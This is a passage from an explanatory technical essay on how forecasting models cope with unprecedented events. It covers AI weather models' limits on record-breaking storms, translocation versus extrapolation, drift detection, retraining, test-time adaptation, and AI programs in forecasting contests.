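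This network's training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind relates to pressure differently in the two. Whether the training data cover a case therefore depends on the combination of inputs, and checking the range of each variable separately would have missed the gap.

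Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts respected a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, a tropical cyclone approximately satisfies

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind around the centre, g gravity and f the effect of the earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, which balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the right. Within about 200 km of the centre, neither the full version nor the one without strong storms kept this balance. The full version still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the other one probably failed for lack of examples and not because it broke this law.

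The experiment used one model and one kind of extreme event. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four processors, so the researchers chose FourCastNet over newer models that need more computation. They expect the limit to apply to other models that learn in the same way, but they did not test any.

### Extrapolation and translocation

Removing strong storms in one basin from the training data hurt forecasts much less than removing them everywhere. The network trained without strong Pacific storms matched the one trained on the full data on 3 of 13 Pacific storms, and it generally did far better than the one trained without any strong storms. It had apparently reused what it learned from strong storms in other oceans.

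Sun and Hassanzadeh call this translocation, which means forecasting an event that is unprecedented in one region by learning from equally strong or stronger events of the same kind elsewhere. Extrapolation means forecasting an event stronger than anything comparable in the training data by learning from weaker ones. In the deletion experiment, FourCastNet could translocate to some extent but not extrapolate.

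Translocation was incomplete even when most strong storms remained in the training data. Sun and colleagues suggest that the networks did worse than the full version because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. That is plausible for the Pacific, which accounted for about half of the deleted snapshots, but less so for the Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9 per cent. A storm's location probably matters too, although the evidence is limited because at most seven of the test storms were in the Atlantic.

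A flood in Dubai provided a test of newer models. On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier's *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, where values are less extreme because they are averaged over larger areas, the 100 km square around the city received 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the training data was 33 mm.

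*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines forecasts from three AI models. Five days ahead, GraphCast (Google DeepMind) and AIFS (the European weather centre, ECMWF) both predicted peak rainfall of more than 50 mm at about the right time and place. The third, FuXi, predicted only about 25 mm.

Dubai's record contained nothing like this storm, but many storms with the same structure had brought as much rain or more to other places in the Northern Hemisphere, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. To find out whether GraphCast relied on them, the researchers fine-tuned it on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm and left Dubai's own history unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the flood then fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures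 correctly.

This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns elsewhere to Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data still contained the powerful storms, but with rainfall capped at 30 mm. A network that could extrapolate well from weaker storms might still have learned from this data, falsely, that powerful storms bring at most 30 mm. The researchers acknowledge that an unambiguous test would require training from scratch without the stronger storms, as in the FourCastNet experiment, and that this was too expensive.

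The study appeared in *Science Advances* on 7 October 2026, according to the Arabic news site Khaberni's *Eight Days Before It Happened, AI Predicted Dubai's Exceptional Rain*. It is very probably the paper that the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth described that month in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events by Learning from Other Regions*. Learning from other regions is an essential condition, because the rain was unprecedented for Dubai but the model had learned from comparable events elsewhere.

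### Why examples elsewhere are not always enough

Having comparable events in the training data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Sun and colleagues also looked at five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type in the Northern Hemisphere from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included heavier ones, yet its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm.

One reason is that such storms are rare and contribute little to the average training error. Another is that ordinary training favours smooth forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 90 mm on one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one cell is perfect half the time and otherwise has a squared error of 90² + 90² = 16,200, so its average is 8,100. A forecast of 45 mm for both cells always has a squared error of 45² + 45² = 4,050. The smoother forecast has the lower average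 error, although it never predicts the 90 mm that will cause the flood.

Networks also tend to learn large patterns before small ones, which researchers call spectral bias. The effect was worse for FuXi. A day before the Dubai flood, its forecast peaked at 44 mm, above the local record, so the low five-day forecast was probably due more to smoothing than to the lack of a precedent. Different training methods might reduce smoothing without new data, but they can't supply examples of an event that has never happened.

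### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Individual storms are a weak basis for general conclusions because each has its own peculiarities. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues therefore systematically compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The comparison covered thousands of record-breaking hot, cold and windy events, as Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

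The physics-based forecast had smaller errors than the AI models on record-breaking weather at nearly all forecast lengths, although AI models do better in typical conditions. The AI models underestimated the frequency and intensity of record-breaking events. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

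The direction of the errors is limited evidence on its own, because selecting record-breaking days can make any uncertain forecast look biased, including a physics-based one. If a day is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 degrees, a forecast of 40 is sensible. A researcher who later selects the days that broke a record will mostly pick those that reached 42, and the forecast will look 2 degrees too low. Comparing learned and physics-based forecasts on the same events therefore gives stronger evidence than the bias itself.

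A local record can still fall within the range of the training data as a whole. A temperature of 40 degrees may be new to London but is ordinary in Seville, so translocation should help with some of these records. Evidently it did not help enough for the AI models to catch up.

### An evaluation of 178 cyclones

Most of this evidence comes from models that produce a single forecast. Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together represent the uncertainty. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) compared three of these newer models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025.

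To score the predicted paths, they turned the positions in each ensemble into a map of probability density, p̂, and calculated

NLL = −average of log p̂(observed position)

over the times at which they compared the models. A lower score means that the ensemble gave more probability to where the storm actually went. Unlike the error of the average path, this score can reward an ensemble that correctly predicts two distinct possible routes.

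FGN, a Google DeepMind model, scored better than IFS-ENS on about 90 per cent of the 41 usable storms from 2025. GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, did so on 78 per cent. FGN's mean score was 12.13, compared with 13.06 for IFS-ENS (lower is better), so on a typical storm FGN gave the observed positions about 2.5 times the probability density that IFS-ENS did. The lead was smaller for 2021–2023, when a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat IFS-ENS on 68 per cent of 106 storms.

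These scores count only the ensemble members in which a tracking program found the storm, and 12 of the 53 storms from 2025 had too few such members. Chalumeau and colleagues also selected storms known to have reached hurricane strength, so the test doesn't penalise a model for predicting storms that never form. Neither limitation is likely to explain the whole advantage, because FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

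FGN and GenCast still underestimated cyclones' peak winds at short and medium forecast lengths, while the average error of IFS-ENS stayed below 10 per cent. Part of the problem may lie in the training data, because ERA5 also underestimates these winds. The AI models' storms remained close to ERA5's in strength even though DeepMind had fine-tuned both models on more recent data with stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove that pretraining caused the bias.

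FGN and GenCast did reproduce the relation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure. Across forecasts, the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. Matching this correlation is a looser requirement than the balance of forces that FourCastNet violated, since a model can rank the storms correctly while underestimating every wind speed.

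### Why the two results are compatible

The deletion experiment and the evaluation of 178 cyclones tested different things, so their results on whether AI models can forecast extreme storms need not conflict. The deletion experiment removed strong storms from the training data, whereas FGN and GenCast had learned from decades of strong cyclones. The 2025 storms were new to these two models, but forecasting them well did not require extrapolation.

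The headline result also concerns where storms go. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare, and even the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms predicted paths about as well as the full version. Removing those storms made its forecasts of strength too low, and the newer models still underestimate strength. That bias doesn't show that they lack support in their training data, because smoothing and ERA5's weak winds could also produce it.

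An independent study of Google's WeatherNext Cyclone model, led by Brian Tang at the University at Albany, found similarly mixed results. The Japanese article *How Far Can AI Typhoon Forecasts Be Relied On?* (Nakamura, 2026) describes the study. For storms from June 2022 to May 2026, the model's wind speed forecasts one to five days ahead had a smaller average error than those of the American weather agency's hurricane model. But its predicted winds were too weak, increasingly so at longer range, and it underestimated rapid strengthening. Observed winds also fell outside its predicted range more often than they should have.

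Forecasters can use such a model if they know its bias. In 2026, the US National Hurricane Center added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that guide its specialists, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In September 2026, DeepMind launched WeatherNext 3, which has a resolution as fine as 5 km instead of 25 km, according to NDTV Profit's *Cyclone Tracking With AI*. The finer grid could reduce the errors in peak winds, but the FGN forecasts in the 178-cyclone study came from WeatherNext 3's predecessor.

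### Synthetic extremes

When the record lacks an event, importance weighting can't help, but researchers can try to simulate the event. A physics-based model can generate storms stronger than any on record, and the AI model can then train on them. In *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), a press release about their work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and others report that as few as five simulated extreme events can substantially improve forecasts of gray swans.

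Simulating storms at random until an extreme one appears is expensive. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, search for one directly. They start from the real weather before a storm and use gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to adjust the starting conditions instead of the weights. In simplified form, they minimise

(forecast − target)² + α × size of the change to the starting conditions,

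where the target is very low pressure at a chosen place and α keeps the changes small. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. After 1,000 steps, the simulated storm turned towards the American East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure of 919 hPa compared with Sandy's 940.

Such a storm is plausible, but the method doesn't give its probability. None of 1,000 simulations with random changes of similar size came close to it. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and Hakim and Agrawal don't know how much this affects the result.

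Learned models can also generate extreme events. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a network called StormGen on rainstorms in southeast Texas. For one test, they withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, then gave the network the first hours of each. In a typical case, about a third of the generated storms came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak intensity.

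This looks like the extrapolation that FourCastNet failed at, but the task was easier because StormGen was instructed to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to work out whether a storm will become extreme. The result suggests that a network can generate plausible storms somewhat beyond its training record on request, which would be useful for testing flood defences.

Simulated storms are credible training data largely because the physical laws used to simulate them also hold for storms that nobody has observed. A lender could also simulate a crisis, but it has no comparable equations for how borrowers behave, so the simulated records would mostly reflect its own assumptions.

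## Adapting the predictor after the change

A lender that can't foresee a lockdown or simulate one convincingly can still adapt to it, which means noticing that the environment has changed and updating the predictor. Adaptation doesn't require features that keep working through the change, but it usually requires outcomes from the new environment, which are scarcest just after the change.

### Detecting a change

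Drift detection means comparing recent data with older data and raising an alarm when the difference is too large to be due to chance. An alarm based on inputs can go off the day they arrive, but it would miss the lockdown. Tracking the predictor's errors measures the loss directly, but is possible only once the outcomes are known.

Suppose the lender makes 100 loans a month to self-employed people, and about 10 of them normally default. If it sets off an alarm whenever 20 or more of a month's loans default, chance alone will trigger the alarm only about once in 40 years. The lockdown raises the default rate to 30 per cent, so the first month affected will almost certainly trigger it. But if the lender learns which loans default only after a year, it will have made about 1,300 loans by then, with about 260 more defaults than it forecast. If the lockdown lasts less than a year, the alarm comes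 after it is over.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the default rate rises only to 13 per cent, a month with 20 defaults is still rare, and the alarm takes about 31 months on average once outcomes start to arrive. It is better to add up the evidence over time with a running total,

S_new = max(0, S_old + defaults − 11.5),

and to raise the alarm when S passes 15. In normal months the total keeps falling back to zero. At a default rate of 13 per cent it rises by about 1.5 a month and triggers the alarm after about 10 months, with a similar rate of false alarms.

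A predictor's own confidence can provide an earlier signal. In *Temp-SCONE*, Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) measure the share of inputs on which a network's confidence falls below a threshold and compare it from one period to the next. Like other alarms on inputs, this needs no outcomes but would miss the lockdown. They also penalise changes in confidence during training, and report that this improves accuracy on altered images as data change over time. But a network trained to keep its confidence steady may also give less warning.

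### How much old data to keep

After a break, old data add bias and new data are few. Suppose a shop has n days of sales from before a jump of size d in average demand, and m days from after it. If daily sales vary around their average with variance σ², the expected squared error of the estimated new average is

- using all data: [n × d/(n + m)]² + σ²/(n + m)
- using only the new data: σ²/m.

The two are equal when

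d²/σ² = 1/n + 1/m.

Therefore, with many old records, the new data alone are better after about σ²/d² days. For example, a bakery has 100 days of records, its daily sales have a standard deviation of 20 loaves, and a competitor's closure raises average daily sales by 10 loaves. The new data alone become better after 4.2 days. The last column of the table shows the best possible weighted average of the old and new means.

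| Days since the jump | All data | New data only | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 400 | 83 |
| 4 | 96 | 100 | 51 |
| 5 | 95 | 80 | 45 |
| 20 | 73 | 20 | 17 |
| 100 | 27 | 4 | 4 |

If the jump were 40 loaves, the bakery should drop the old data on the first day. If it were only 2 loaves, dropping the old data would never help. The best weighting beats both simple choices, but the bakery has to know d to calculate it.

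The bakery also has to know that a jump has occurred. At the crossing point, after 4 days, the jump equals only one standard error of the difference between the old and new averages, which is too small to raise an alarm. The jump doesn't reach three standard errors until day 56. A cautious alarm therefore keeps false alarms rare, but it leaves the bakery making forecasts from outdated records for weeks.

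ADWIN, a detector that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, automatically chooses how many recent records to keep in its window. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points, and drops the older part when the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The window therefore grows until the data change, and then shrinks.

### Retraining and online learning

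Periodic retraining is the simplest way to adapt:

1. Wait for the outcomes of recent cases.
2. Choose how far back the training data should go, and train a new version.
3. Compare the old and new versions on recent cases that neither has used in training.
4. Use the better one until the next scheduled retraining.

With monthly retraining, an average of half a month passes between a change and the next retraining, on top of the delay in observing outcomes. The comparison in step 3 also uses up new cases that could have gone into training.

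Online learning updates the predictor after every outcome. For the bakery's average, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + a × (today's sales − old estimate),

where a sets the speed. With a = 0.1, the error left over from the jump halves about every 7 days, and random variation in daily sales adds a squared error of about 21 in the long run. With a = 0.5, it halves every day, but the random variation adds 133. The bakery would do better to ignore the jump forever, at a squared error of 104.

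Fast updating of a neural network can also overwrite what it learned from old cases. Some methods limit this by penalising changes to weights that mattered for those cases. This helps after a temporary shock, when the old relation returns, but it slows adaptation after a lasting regime change. An easy alternative is to save a copy of the network before updating it.

In *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?*, Shi (2022) simulated households that learn by trial and error how much to spend and how much money to hold. When the simulated government began to expand the money supply faster, the households kept their old habits through many periods of low returns. Part of the delay was probably because they learned from stored experience, which at first came mostly from before the change. Households adapted sooner if they tried more random actions or had already experienced a structural change.

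The lender similarly needs to experiment. If it stops lending to self-employed people after the alarm, it can't observe whether they would repay new loans, so it can't tell when they become reliable again. To find out, it would have to keep making a few loans that its predictor rates as too risky.

### Test-time adaptation without outcomes

Test-time adaptation updates a network using only the new inputs. The best-known method is Tent, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021. It works on networks that rescale each internal feature to a standard average and spread:

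1. Take a batch of new inputs, such as photographs in fog.
2. Recompute each feature's average and spread from this batch. If fog has halved a feature's values, this restores their usual range.
3. Measure how uncertain the outputs are by their entropy, −Σ p × ln p, summed over the possible labels.
4. Slightly change the scale and offset of each feature to reduce the entropy, then continue with the next batch.

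An output of 60 per cent "cat" and 40 per cent "dog" has an entropy of 0.67, while 90 and 10 per cent gives 0.33. Tent pushes the network from the first output towards the second. This helps if the more likely label is usually right, as it often is when images are only blurred or noisy. But a network that labels every image "cat" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, so minimising entropy can also produce a useless predictor.

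Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods for adapting a network to changed data can fail when batches are small, when they mix several kinds of shift, or when label frequencies change. The network may end up giving every image the same label. That same year, Ori Press and colleagues tested adaptation methods on long streams of changing images. All but one eventually became less accurate than a network that never adapted. Resetting the network to its original weights at regular intervals worked as well as these methods or better.

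In the lockdown, test-time adaptation would only make the lender's predictor more certain of outdated answers.

### Adapting from examples in context

In in-context adaptation, a pretrained model receives recent cases alongside the new case and uses them to infer the current relation between inputs and outcome, without changing its weights. Foundation models for tables work this way.

The bakery example shows what pretraining can add. Suppose that a model has learned from thousands of other shops that jumps in demand are typically about 10 loaves. Its best estimate after m new days then moves a fraction

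m/(m + σ²/10²) = m/(m + 4)

of the way from the old average to the new one. This is close to the best weighting in the table, although the model doesn't know the size of this particular jump. The pretrained model has learned how much environments usually change, so it can act sensibly on four days of data.

The same knowledge is harmful if the change is much larger than usual. After a jump of 40 loaves, the model would still move only halfway in four days, and its squared error would be about 425, compared with 100 for an estimate from the new data alone. A more flexible model might detect the larger jump from the data, but only if its pretraining included some jumps of that size.

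### Slow adaptation or harder data

Like Koh and colleagues in *WILDS*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, allow for the possibility that the new cases are simply harder. They compare the old model with one trained on the later period:

adaptation score = (average accuracy of the old model in later periods) / (average accuracy of models trained on those periods).

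On the school portraits from *Wild-Time*, one model's accuracy was about 99 per cent within its training period around 1970 but 77 per cent afterwards. Its adaptation score, which compares it with models trained on the later portraits, was about 90 per cent, so those models must have reached only about 86 per cent. By this measure, the model lost about 13 of the 22 points because the later portraits were harder to classify and about 9 because it was trained on older ones.

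The split is only approximate because the retrained models aren't perfect. Iovine and colleagues call the retrained model an "oracle", but cap the ratio at 1 when the old model beats it. A retrained model may also do badly because it had too little data from its period, and in the score this would look the same as harder data.

They also ran tests on satellite images from the same benchmark. The table shows four of their six methods, with accuracies and scores in per cent. The last column gives the average number of years the old model kept at least 60 per cent of the retrained model's accuracy.

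| Method | Accuracy, same period | Accuracy, later periods | Adaptation score | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.9 | 25.7 | 74.6 | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuning on each new period | 32.5 | 27.1 | 75.9 | 5.1 |
| Updating with protection of important old weights | 30.8 | 26.8 | 80.1 | 4.8 |
| Features learned without labels, plus a streaming learner | 32.8 | 21.3 | 63.4 | 2.9 |

Protecting old weights gives the highest score, but fine-tuning is more accurate both within the training period and later. The score rises when a method's retrained version is weak, so the score can't replace accuracy for choosing a predictor.

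Another measure counts the years until the change in accuracy becomes statistically evident. Iovine and colleagues found values of about six years for most methods and describe this as a common limit on adaptation. But in eight of the ten fine-tuning cases, no change became evident within the six-year test. These cases were recorded as 7, so the average for fine-tuning mostly reflects the length of the test. This measure also compares later accuracy with accuracy at the time of training, so harder data can trigger it. All of the measures describe how long a predictor lasts without new labels, not how quickly it recovers once it receives them, and researchers can compute them only after all the later labels are in.

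### Whether learned features save new labels

The number of new cases a predictor needs depends on how much it has to relearn. In linear regression, the squared error from estimating k weights from m new cases is roughly k × σ²/m, where σ² is the noise variance. Estimating a last layer with 20 weights therefore takes about 20 times as many cases as estimating a single average with the same error. Learned features help if pretraining has already combined the raw data into a few quantities that matter in the new regime, or if only a few weights have to change. They can also increase the number of cases needed, because deep networks often pass hundreds or thousands of features to the last layer.

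Radford and colleagues found that better features can cut the number of labelled images needed to about a quarter. On average over 20 datasets, a last layer fitted to CLIP's features with four labelled images per class was nearly as accurate as the best one fitted to other public networks' features with sixteen. The experiment compared learned features with one another on new tasks, not before and after a change in the same task.

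Iovine and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage shrinks when labels are plentiful. On images from the same period as the training data, features learned without labels were only 0.9 points more accurate than ordinary training for satellite images and 0.3 points more accurate for portraits. On later images, they were 4.4 points less accurate for satellite images and 1 point more accurate for portraits. Iovine and colleagues did not vary the number of new labels, which would test this directly.

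Hand-chosen features can reduce the number of labels needed for the same reason. In Goodarzi and colleagues' study, four features were enough for the hydraulic valve, so an engineer would have had few weights to refit after a change.

### Forecasting with fresh information

Language models often adapt by searching for recent information before they answer. If a model was trained before an election, its training data doesn't include the winner, but a news article can supply the result. The search adds a missing feature, as a record of which businesses are open would in the lender example.

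Such forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, their average squared error, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50 per cent. The blogger accelxr reports in *Automated Oracle* that one system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it on live market questions. Without search it did worse than always answering 50 per cent, so it must often have been confident and wrong. The live test covered only 64 markets, and if the search could find the current odds, part of the gain came from other people's forecasts. accelxr also cites a study by Chandak and colleagues in which retrieval raised accuracy by 9 to 18 per cent across several families of models.

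Giving an old model recent information doesn't fully make up for its age. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a test called Daily Oracle in which accuracy fell over four years by 21.5 per cent on true-or-false questions and 11.3 per cent on multiple-choice ones. Retrieving news articles reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. This may be because the model learned from old text how events usually follow from one another, as well as facts, and a few news articles may not correct those patterns.

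Searching more sources does not reliably improve forecasts. Among makers of forecasting programs surveyed in autumn 2025, those who used more research sources tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. In spring 2026 the correlation was 0.19 and could easily have been due to chance, according to Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*.

Researchers also have to test such systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, since the training data or search results may contain the answers to past questions. Prompting the model to ignore those answers doesn't solve this.

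### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026 an AI program won Metaculus's seasonal Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of oil and the course of a hantavirus outbreak. Other AI programs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

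The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, so Metaculus's comparisons with its professional forecasters are a harder test. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared teams of ten professionals and the ten best programs on 99 questions. The programs scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025 they had been 20 points behind. For summer 2026, the season of the Cup win, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every program.

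The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a separate test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that conclusion, arguing that programs that follow market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. In its example, a question about interest rates, Good Judgment's human forecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the objection applies to any method that gives much weight to the latest data.

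Fresh information accounts for only part of the programs' progress. Metaculus gave dozens of language models the same instructions and news summaries, and their scores still differed widely. The winning program in spring 2026 did much more research. It queried several news and search services in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question and combined repeated forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes another competitor's program that read Amharic election results in official documents from Ethiopia.

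These contests are weak evidence about sudden breaks. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells the models to favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This improves the average forecast in calm times but delays the response to a real change. The published averages don't show how the programs did on questions where the status quo ended, and the Cup's four-month horizon leaves out slower changes.

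### Losses before each update, and responses after it

Even the best method makes errors before it adapts. After the first day, the bakery's best possible estimate still has a squared error of 83, compared with 104 if it had ignored the new sales. If the serious mistakes all happen on the first day, as with a flood or a market crash, learning from that day comes too late to prevent them.

Opponents can make each update obsolete. Suppose malware authors need two days to find a way past each new version of a detector. A company that updates weekly is then protected for only two days in seven, however accurate each new version is on the latest attacks. Updating every two days would protect it all week, until the malware authors become faster. When people respond to the forecast itself, as drivers do to traffic reports, frequent retraining can keep the forecasts oscillating.

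Forecasting programs used for betting face the same problem. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose program came fifth in the Cup, has earned 6 per cent since June on $100,000 in a prediction market by betting when its program's forecast differs from the market price. These profits should shrink as more programs trade on the same news, just as the returns on published stock-market strategies did.
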